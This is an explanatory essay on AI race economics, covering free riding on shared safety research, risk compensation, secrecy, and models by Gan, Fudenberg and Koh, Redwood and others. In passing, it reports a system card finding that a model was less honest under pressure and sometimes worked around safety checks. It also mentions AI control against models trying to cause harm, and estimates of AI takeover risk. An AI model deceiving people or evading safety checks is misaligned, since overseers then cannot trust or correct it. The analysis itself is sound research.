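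Labs' beliefs about the source of danger therefore affect how they respond to shared safety research. A lab that expects only the first powerful system to be dangerous has more reason to free ride than one that also fears an accident at a competitor. All of these results leave out other causes of offsetting behaviour, such as a general willingness to take more risk once risk-taking has smaller downsides. In Gan's model, for example, labs speed up when their safety research becomes more productive, which offsets 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

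### How far the numbers are from real labs

The safety shares in the worked model range from a third to three quarters, far above what anyone reports for a real lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers, so safety gets about 9 percent of research computing. It also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. That minimum matches only the lowest share in the model.

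A safety share of one eleventh corresponds to R = 10. With b = 0 and no spillovers, this requires m = 20, which means that a lab with 10 percent more capability wins 87 percent of the time. If two such labs published all their safety work, each would cut its safety share from 9.1 to 4.8 percent, and usable safety would rise only from 0.091 to 0.095. Free riding would cancel 95 percent of the gain they would get if they kept their safety shares unchanged. If half of their capability work leaked instead, each lab would raise its safety share to 23 percent.

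This calculation assumes that labs spend so little on safety because of the race. They may also spend little because they think disaster is unlikely, have too few safety researchers, or earn money from capability whether or not they win. If those are the real reasons, R is smaller than 10 and publishing safety work does more good than the calculation suggests.

### The older economics of spillovers

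Economists studied the same trade-off long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), Michael Spence showed that spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research but lower the industry's total cost of reaching a given level of knowledge. If a subsidy restores the incentive, the industry can do better with spillovers than without them.

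d'Aspremont and Jacquemin put the trade-off into a formula. In their model, going from no spillover to complete spillover exactly halves the research that each competing firm does. Each firm can now use all of its rival's research, so its usable total ends where it began. The total is highest in between, at β = 0.5. This is another case in which free riding can cancel the whole benefit of sharing.

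D'Aspremont and Jacquemin then let the firms choose their research jointly while still competing for customers. When β is above 0.5, joint choice raises research, more than doubling it as β approaches 1. When β is below 0.5, joint choice lowers research. A firm's research cuts its own costs, which hurts its rival, but also cuts the rival's costs, which helps it. The help outweighs the harm only when more than half the research spills over, and firms that choose jointly take both effects into account. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin later published an erratum to correct a reversed inequality and other misprints, and restated both results.

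If the two labs in the AI race chose their effort jointly, they would do more safety work than if they chose separately, because one lab's safety work never directly harms the other. They would do less capability work whenever κ is below 1, since one lab's capability work then lowers the other's chance of winning. In the worked model, they would put all their effort into safety, because capability only shifts the chance of winning from one lab to the other. Real labs and their customers value capability for its own sake, so this extreme result is not a guide to policy.

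### What the model leaves out

In the worked model, each lab chooses once and all knowledge arrives at once. In reality, a lab can wait and learn from its rivals' experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to free ride on what their rivals learn by experimenting. The worked model includes free riding on research but not free riding by delay. It also leaves out the possibility that a lab could use a lead over its rivals to work on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats the race as continuous and adds a lag between a lab's internal progress and when others can see it.

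The formula applies only to identical labs. If lab A has 1.5 times lab B's resources, with m = 2, b = 0 and no spillovers, lab A wins 60 percent of the time. Lab A spends 56 percent of its resources on safety, and lab B spends 45 percent of its own. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had a similar result. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and they were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so.

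However, a larger lead does not always make a race safer. According to McKay Jensen's summary of the industrial-policy paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, an overwhelming advantage lets the leader spend more on safety, but a small advantage can be worse than none because the laggard may give up safety to catch up. A leak may therefore make a race less safe if it brings a distant laggard close enough to compete.

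Free riding gets stronger as more labs join the race. With m = 2, b = 0 and no spillovers, each lab spends 50 percent on safety when there are two labs and 38 percent when there are five. If all five publish their safety work, each spends 11 percent, but usable safety rises from 0.38 to 0.56 because each lab can use the work of all five.

The first result agrees in direction with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Gan finds that the effect of adding labs depends on how danger adds up. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays fixed as labs join, each lab races harder. If each new lab adds danger of its own, each lab may slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

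The model takes σ and κ as given, but labs partly choose them. When b = 0, a lab gains nothing from making its rival's system safer, and loses something if the rival responds by racing harder. No lab would then choose to publish safety work alone, even if both would be better off if both published. Labs also choose what to reveal about their progress. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing each side's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. With their illustrative values, the effect reverses at about m = 6.

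## Why free safety knowledge can lead racers to take more risk

A lab that gets a safety method from a rival may free ride by doing less safety research of its own. It may also build or release a more dangerous system than it would have without the method. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made risk-taking less dangerous.

Free riding and compensation can each happen without the other. Free riding requires someone else to supply the knowledge, but a lab can also compensate for its own discoveries. Free riding appears in a lab's research budget, while compensation appears in how capable its deployed systems are, how many people can use them and how closely anyone supervises them. A lab could therefore double its safety research and still compensate. The worked model could not separate the two responses, because effort saved on safety could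 only go to capability. With b = 0, publication did not change S/K, the ratio of safety knowledge to capability knowledge.

According to Modeling Cooperation, a research group that studies competition over AI, people who use safety devices such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually offset part of the benefit, but not all of it, by taking more risk. The group expects more of this compensation in AI, because a company that takes more risk can also overtake its rivals. Compensation can be a problem even without a race, especially where the harm falls on outsiders and no regulation limits it.

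### The curve of safety and performance

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask how a safety breakthrough could fail to make anyone safer. In their scenario, researchers find a way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act on human values, with little loss of performance, and they share it with every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

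The model behind the app uses a downward-sloping curve to show the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A shared breakthrough moves the whole curve outward. A company can then be safer at the same performance or build a more powerful system at the same level of safety, and competition pushes it towards performance.

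A simplified version with two identical firms makes it possible to calculate how much risk they take. Each firm chooses the performance p of its system, and the chance that the system causes a disaster is d × p. At d = 1, a firm can choose a performance of 0.2 and be 80 percent safe, or 0.5 and be 50 percent safe. The rule for winning is the same as for the labs in the worked model, with m = 2. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the loser gets nothing. Neither firm does any safety research, so neither can free ride.

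Let p be a system's performance and d its danger per unit of performance, so that its risk of disaster is dp. In an even race, a firm that raises its performance by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by 1 percent of its former value, but lowers the chance that its system is safe, 1 − dp, by dp/(1 − dp) percent. These effects balance when dp = 1/2, so the firms settle at a 50 percent risk of disaster whatever d is. If a breakthrough halves d from 1 to 0.5, both firms double their performance from 0.5 to 1, and the risk stays at 50 percent. The firms don't profit, since each still wins half the time and half of its wins still end in disaster. Any gain goes to customers who value performance.

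The firms' extra risk-taking cancels the breakthrough's whole safety benefit because the breakthrough halves the danger at every level of performance, so it removes more risk from a powerful system than from a weak one. Suppose a new method instead removes a fixed 20 percentage points of risk, however capable the system is. If the firms kept their performance at 0.5, the risk would fall from 50 to 30 percent. But they raise it to 0.6, which brings the risk to 40 percent and cancels half the benefit.

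Firms may also be unable to go any faster. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. The table shows the breakthrough that lowers d again, with every firm's performance capped at 0.75.

| Risk per unit of performance (d) | Performance each firm chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 50% |
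| 0.67 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 19% |

Safety research does not lower the risk until d has fallen by a third. By then the firms have reached the boundary, and each further advance has its full effect on the risk. Modeling Cooperation finds the same pattern in the original model and concludes, counterintuitively, that safety advances may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies already operate at the boundary. Fairly careful companies can still become less careful, so small advances may do less good among them.

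A laboratory race offers some support for the idea that many racers have little room left to take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants often chose unsafe development at every level of private risk, including the highest, so they could not choose it much more often if it became safer. But they could choose only between safe and unsafe development, while a real lab can always try for a more powerful system. The boundary also moves, because better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given performance. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety advance might itself encourage research that pushes the boundary out. Some compensation would then return, though probably less than among firms far from the boundary.

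In principle, racers could respond to a safety advance by taking so much more risk that everyone ends up in greater danger. Modeling Cooperation says this requires a safety improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race. It calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers a net rise in risk highly unlikely in practice.

In the two-firm example, risk can rise overall if the contest depends on the gap in performance instead of the ratio. Suppose a lead of 0.1 wins 60 percent of the time, however advanced both firms are. The risk again starts at 50 percent, but when d halves, the firms triple their performance and the risk rises to 75 percent. If the method instead removes a fixed 20 points of risk, the risk only returns to 50 percent. Gap contests are common in this literature, so assuming one may be less restrictive than requiring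 that a safety method keep working on far more powerful systems. Even so, the offset in Gan's gap contest was only about a third.

### When cheaper inputs buy more safety

Safety also depends on the price of computing power, and Jensen and colleagues ask whether labs invest more in safety when that price falls. Unlike a safety breakthrough, cheaper computing power makes both safety and performance easier to achieve. Labs with more of it will not necessarily be more careful.

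In the model, a lab's performance is proportional to the computing power it devotes to performance, raised to the power β. Its odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to its safety computing raised to the power α, divided by its performance raised to the power θ. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies these odds by 2^(α − θβ), which improves them only if the exponent is positive. For identical labs, cheaper computing power therefore makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

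If α = β = 0.5, safety and performance both scale with the square root of computing power, and the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose a lab has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of four to one) and doubles its computing power without changing how it divides that power between safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to 74 percent, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes.

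Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow. This would make cheap computing power less worrying, but the finding concerns chatbots that avoid harmful answers. θ could even be negative for products that nobody buys unless they are safe, such as self-driving cars.

The effect of help also depends on who gets it. A large enough subsidy to one lab can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because an overwhelming lead lets that lab concentrate on safety. This assumes that the lab wants capability only to win, since a lab that values advanced AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance. Moderate subsidies are less reliable. In one example, one lab is twice as productive as its rival, and the subsidy halves the price of computing power for the lab that receives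 it. Helping the more productive lab is best if safety becomes moderately harder as performance rises, but giving no subsidy is best if safety becomes much harder.

Helping the more cautious lab can also backfire. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a lab that believes safety is hard does more good than subsidising a rival that believes it is trivially easy, but the opposite can be true when their beliefs are closer together. If the labs differ instead in how much they fear the costs of disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less fearful one, because the more fearful one gives up less safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many parameter values and did not prove that they always hold.

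### The argument that safety research can backfire

Sometimes a lab faces a yes-or-no choice about releasing a system, rather than a smooth range of options. Suppose a lab will release a system only if it estimates the risk of disaster at below 10 percent. Its new system carries a 15 percent risk, so the lab holds it back. A rival then publishes a method that cuts the risk to 8 percent, and the lab releases the system. The public now faces an 8 percent risk from a system that would otherwise have stayed in the lab. Since most of the harm would fall on others, the lab's limit may be much higher than the public would accept. The method still makes the public safer if the lab, or a competitor with a similar system, would soon have gone ahead anyway.

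Worries of this kind are not new. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) already contains the warning that pursuing safety agendas can sometimes hasten AI risks, along with a proposal that researchers report effects on capabilities next to their safety results. Much of that concern is about safety research that itself raises capability. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, makes an argument that would hold even if safety research had no such side effect:

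1. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise some safety problems, which Dai calls legible, but not others, which are illegible.
2. They are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow its deployment, while a problem they recognise looks unsolved. They may well deploy it despite a problem they do not recognise.
3. Solving a recognised problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the unrecognised problems.

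Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it. A line of research can go from helpful to harmful once it draws leaders' attention to its problem while others remain hidden.

The claim that leaders wait for recognised problems to be solved is open to doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and, in rare cases, worked around safety checks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public anyway. If leaders tolerate known problems, solving one of them speeds deployment less than Dai supposes and still removes a danger. But Anthropic has also held a model back until it had better safeguards,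 so the claim is sometimes right.

One commenter distrusted this kind of argument, in which people should avoid a good thing because others will respond badly to it. The usual answer, the commenter wrote, is that "good things are good", or that someone should fix the bad response. Dai replied that the same reasoning would excuse capability research, which also does harm only if someone deploys too early or fails to secure the result. The commenter saw a difference because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing.

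Dai also anticipates an objection, based on the work of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving hidden problems may first require solving recognised ones. Work on aligning today's models, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, may teach researchers what they need to align much stronger systems. Dai responds by asking whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. The commenter who distrusted the form of Dai's argument worried instead that the ways people make progress on recognised problems often make the hidden ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example.

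The amount of time lost matters more than any of these replies. Suppose solving a recognised problem removes 10 percentage points of risk and brings deployment forward by a year. The work backfires only if another year of research on hidden problems would have removed more than 10 points. Dai does not estimate either quantity. The argument is strongest where hidden problems are large and researchers are making quick progress on them. It is weak where few people are working on them and the extra year would be wasted.

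Safety research could also raise total risk without any lab becoming more reckless. For example, a careful lab might have a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster if it wins, and a careless one a 30 percent risk. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 17.5 percent. A new method then cuts the careful lab's risk to 2 percent but slows it down, so that it wins only 40 percent of the time. The careless lab ignores the method. The overall risk rises to 18.8 percent because the careless lab is now more likely to win. If the method had not slowed the careful lab, the overall risk would have fallen to 16 percent. A rule that made both labs apply the method would remove the careful lab's disadvantage.

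### What a lab does with a cheaper safeguard

A lab may use free safety knowledge to reduce its risk or to move faster, depending on whether it holds its slowdown or its risk fixed. Suppose a monitor cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent and slows a lab by 20 percent, and then a published improvement halves the slowdown. A lab willing to lose 20 percent of its speed can add another safeguard and bring the risk below 5 percent, while a lab content with a 5 percent risk keeps the extra speed.

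Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) separates the same two quantities. Better safety technology lets a developer get more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, while a larger safety budget means giving up more usefulness. Redwood describes two situations where this distinction is useful. A "rushed reasonable developer" has sound priorities but faces a constraint, such as a competitor a year behind whose success it thinks would be disastrous. Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risks, but people with influence can extract concessions. For example, employees might threaten to quit, and the company might agree to any measures they choose up to some total cost. Such a company behaves like the lab with the fixed 20 percent, and better safety technology is then almost entirely a gain.

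Redwood also points out that a reasonable developer may spend more on safety when its capabilities improve, if each further gain in speed matters less than the last. It expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds, because capability advances also spill over to rivals.

Many decisions do not fit the model, because companies often adopt safeguards to satisfy someone whose idea of safety differs from the researchers'. If the pressure comes from employees with hasty opinions, the company will do whatever appeases them with the fewest resources. Outside risk assessors must focus on points they can justify to their audience. Legislators must choose measures in advance and get them past company lobbyists, and they prefer measures that outsiders can verify. A legal cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would lead companies to choose safeguards efficiently again, but Redwood finds such a cap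 implausible. It expects companies to impose a risk of 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a cap.

In these cases, a free safety method may spread for its political appeal rather than for the danger it removes. This can lead to a worse form of risk compensation, in which a company wins permission to deploy more widely by adopting a safeguard that does little beyond reassuring its critics, and so takes more risk without the safety gain that was supposed to offset it. Redwood therefore favours methods that work even when a company applies them half-heartedly. Its main example is AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than they can evaluate a model's values.

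### Evidence from AI companies

Showing compensation would require a safety advance, a riskier deployment that the lab would not have chosen without it, and some measure of how much of the benefit the deployment cancelled. The second is the hardest to establish, since labs release more capable models every few months anyway. The best test would follow a published method that rival labs adopted at different times. If adopters then gave their models more autonomy or lighter supervision than comparable labs that had not yet adopted it, that would point to compensation. The public evidence comes mostly from one company and concerns its own safeguards, so it cannot support that comparison.

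Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, comes closest to describing risk compensation. Anthropic said the model was the best-aligned it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by leading them up harder climbs. It wrote that greater scope and skill can "more than cancel out an increase in caution". Anthropic also wrote that it had seen unprecedented reliability in the model and had "accordingly" come to use it broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

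That word links a safety gain to a decision to supervise less, as compensation predicts. But reliability also makes a model more useful, and this model was much more capable than its predecessors, so it would probably have been used more widely even without better alignment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, shows the same mixture of causes. The company's monitoring and alignment testing had improved, yet it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", mainly because of the model's capabilities. It concluded that keeping pace with those capabilities was not enough and that work on reducing risk had to speed up.

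A release two months later is a clearer example of a safety advance that allowed riskier deployment. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company would widen access only once it had sufficient safeguards. In June, Anthropic judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Classifiers send requests about hacking, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model, in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. An outside bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

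So the safeguards led to the release, as Anthropic had said they would. It is unclear whether this put the public in more danger. Many more people gained access to a powerful model, but with restrictions that the selected users of Mythos Preview did not face. Anthropic also did not get the safeguards free from a rival, so the case is not direct evidence about spillovers.

Later changes in Anthropic's risk estimates do not settle the matter. By September the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to wider use. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, though it was not slowing development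 broadly. If safety was the reason, holding the model back is consistent with a fixed limit on risk. A lab with such a limit would release the model once better safeguards, whatever their source, brought the risk below that limit.

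## What keeping capability knowledge secret does to a race

In the worked model, letting half of capability knowledge leak lowered the chance of disaster under every assumption. But the labs in that model were identical and chose only once, so neither ever had a lead. A real leader could use its lead time to work on safety before a rival overtakes it, and leaks shorten that time. Secrecy therefore gives a leader more time for safety, but it also makes racing more rewarding, because each lab keeps its discoveries to itself.

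A lab can hide its methods, its progress, or both. Hiding methods lowers the capability spillover rate, κ. Hiding progress does not affect κ, but it changes how rivals respond, because they cannot tell whether a competitor has slowed down or sped up.

### How much time secrecy buys

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 11 percent of the remaining capability gap each month and at the start supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn as the gap closes.

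If the leader guards its methods well enough to halve the rate at which rivals learn them, the 12 months stretch to about 15, with Gan's other values unchanged. If rivals learn nothing, they stretch to about 20. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts later danger to 36 percent, and 20 months would cut it to 17 percent. Perfect secrecy therefore adds about eight months, which are valuable if the leader uses them for safety research.

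These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 percent follows from them and the model's other assumptions. As a rough historical comparison, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

Secrecy delays a rival less if the rival has a lot of computing power. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, since it can make most of the progress itself. Lead time also shrinks as chips accumulate. If both countries pause for two years while their computing power keeps growing, the time the follower would need to catch up by breaking the pause falls from 12 months to less than six, although the capability gap is the same.

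It also matters when a leader uses up its lead. Gan finds that a monthly cap on risk can lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe while raising the overall chance of one. The cap slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

### How much secrecy adds to the urge to race

Gan's model of three competing labs, in which the prize goes to one of them, measures the opposite effect. It asks how large a reduction in risk a lab must get before it accepts one more month of delay. If a common rule bound all three labs, they would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the race. That just makes up for getting their profits a month later. Racing labs demand a cut of 8.3 points, for three reasons:

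- Waiting costs them the same 0.25 points.
- Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it demands three times as large a cut for the same cost of waiting. This adds 0.5 points.
- Each lab also gives up some of its chance of winning the prize. This adds 7.5 points.

The last reason, the contest, depends on how much a head start helps. In Gan's calibration, a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent. Gan chose the size of that advantage so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research, rather than estimating it from data.

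The contest exists only because labs keep their discoveries to themselves. In the variant where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, each lab's research advances every lab's frontier, and the required cut falls from 8.3 points to 0.25. The uncounted danger also disappears, because a lab that does a third of the shared research is responsible for a third of the speed-up and a third of the danger, so it weighs the two against each other as the whole industry would.

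The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that full coordination would achieve. If each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and ending the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. These two shares average 65 percent. If the risk of racing at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. The contest is therefore the main cause only in Gan's more dangerous scenario.

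More safety work lowers the risk much less if the labs keep racing. When every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The labs also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which offsets part of the benefit. If they put 25 percent into safety and also moved at the coordinated pace, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

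In one of Gan's models, publishing capability findings would calm a race between domestic labs, but in the other it would give a foreign follower more to learn from and so shorten the leader's lead. Neither model shows which effect is larger, because the three labs in the first are equals and the foreign follower in the second races whatever the leader does.

### When the lead matters more than the temptation

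The worked model can include both effects if the labs are unequal. Suppose two labs have four units of effort between them, split evenly or three to one. Only the winner can cause a disaster, safety knowledge does not spread, and a lab gains nothing from a rival's safe win (b = 0). The winner avoids disaster with probability S/3, where S is its own safety knowledge. The table gives the chance of disaster once each lab has chosen its best safety share.

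| Split of effort | Decisiveness (m) | Capability secret (κ = 0) | Half of capability leaks (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| Even | 4 | 78% | 60% |
| Even | 10 | 89% | 75% |
| Three to one | 2 | 47% | 40% |
| Three to one | 4 | 47% | 45% |
| Three to one | 10 | 43% | 48% |

Secrecy is safer only in the last row, where the lead is large and the race is very decisive. Leaks make both labs more careful even there, but the larger lab raises the share of its effort devoted to safety only from 61 to 62 percent. The smaller lab raises its share from 10 to 28 percent, which still leaves it much less careful than the larger lab. Leaks also raise the smaller lab's chance of winning from 6 to 19 percent, and this adds more risk than the extra care removes.

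A small lead allows little safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues show this for the extreme case in which the state with the better-performing system always wins and both states know each other's capability. If b = 0, the laggard drops all precautions, so the leader can give up only as much performance for safety as it has in its lead. If full safety reduces performance by one unit, a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.4 ahead runs a 60 percent risk. If b is 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety, because the laggard no longer finds it worthwhile to drop every precaution.

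These calculations assume that a leader puts any effort it can spare into safety, but a leader may not do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

The laggard's response matters as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a dangerous technology grows by chance, one level at a time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity and plays the same role as 1 − b.

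Suppose a laggard that would otherwise lose can rush out a system with a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. If neither happens, it still loses. Let e measure how bad losing is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Rushing is worthwhile if e is above 1/3. If the chance of winning is only 2 percent, e must be above 0.83. A laggard that is far behind therefore tends to give up, while one that is closer may take the risk. The leader may then deploy early too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

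Stafford and colleagues find that a gap between rivals is safer than a tie when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a tie is safer, because a state that has caught up can compete with a version it understands better. Better secrecy could therefore make a race more dangerous if it keeps a rival behind but leaves it enough chance of winning to gamble on a version it understands poorly. Even tighter secrecy could make the race safer by leaving the rival with almost no chance.

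Poor secrecy can also change how the leader behaves. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other, a state with a temporary advantage will have a reason to exploit it quickly and take greater risks. A leader is more likely to spend lead time on safety if it expects to keep the lead.

Their model also shows risk compensation, which is strongest between milder rivals. In one example with enmity e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Slightly above that, the laggard can hold back, and the overall risk is lower. Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make the race more dangerous. At higher enmity, states are already willing to deploy riskier versions, so safety improvements start to help sooner.

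### Two firms and a shared safety threshold

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that respond to each other over time. At every moment each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1.

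A frontier at or below the threshold carries no danger. Above the threshold, the hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs) grows with the frontier's distance from it, though the model also allows a constant hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

In the model, both firms face the same threshold, so neither can be safer than the other at the same capability. This is the limiting case of fully shared safety knowledge (σ = 1), while capability does not spread at all (κ = 0). There is no free riding, because the threshold advances whatever the firms do.

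Pacing means advancing at speed g, which keeps the frontier at the threshold. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own slower progress and gains (1 − g)β from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses the whole (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it actually is. The two losses divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

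If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever earns at least as much as it would if both raced. That is more than pacing would bring, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace.

If the hazard is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can get both to pace by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then races. The leader would slow down only if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

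If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains by pacing for a while.

The table shows how the regions move when safety research speeds up, for α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Safety advances at g = 0.5 | Safety advances at g = 0.8 |
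|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.3 | Racing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth, but it does not always remove the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. At g = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium if the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. As g approaches 1, this limit falls only to about 4, because racing firms then pull away from the threshold so slowly that racing adds little danger as well as little growth.

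Some safety advances would make it less dangerous to be above the threshold without moving the threshold faster. These would lower the effective hazard, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a lower hazard favours racing. A shared method that lets firms handle risky systems a little better could therefore undermine restraint, while one that makes more capable systems safe could support it. If capability is already far above the threshold, even firms that would otherwise pace keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining in danger throughout.

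### Hiding progress as well as methods

In an extension of the model, a firm keeps new capabilities internal for a fixed lag before deploying them. Its rival cannot see them until they are deployed, which is also when they begin to bring profit and danger. The threat of a race supports pacing in the middle region, but the lag lets a firm that breaks the arrangement race unseen for that long. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both have the same top speed.

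Pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. With g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3, and the other values from the table, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing survives any lag, and if it is below the lower limit, pacing does not survive any lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every lag and every level of hazard. If two firms are level and one slows alone, the other still pushes the frontier just as far, so the firm that slowed gives up profit without reducing the danger.

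Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. The evaluator would need to report only how capable the internal models are, so firms could keep their training methods secret without making pacing harder to sustain.

Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Racing may also cause the secrecy that makes it hard to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on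 essential safety research.

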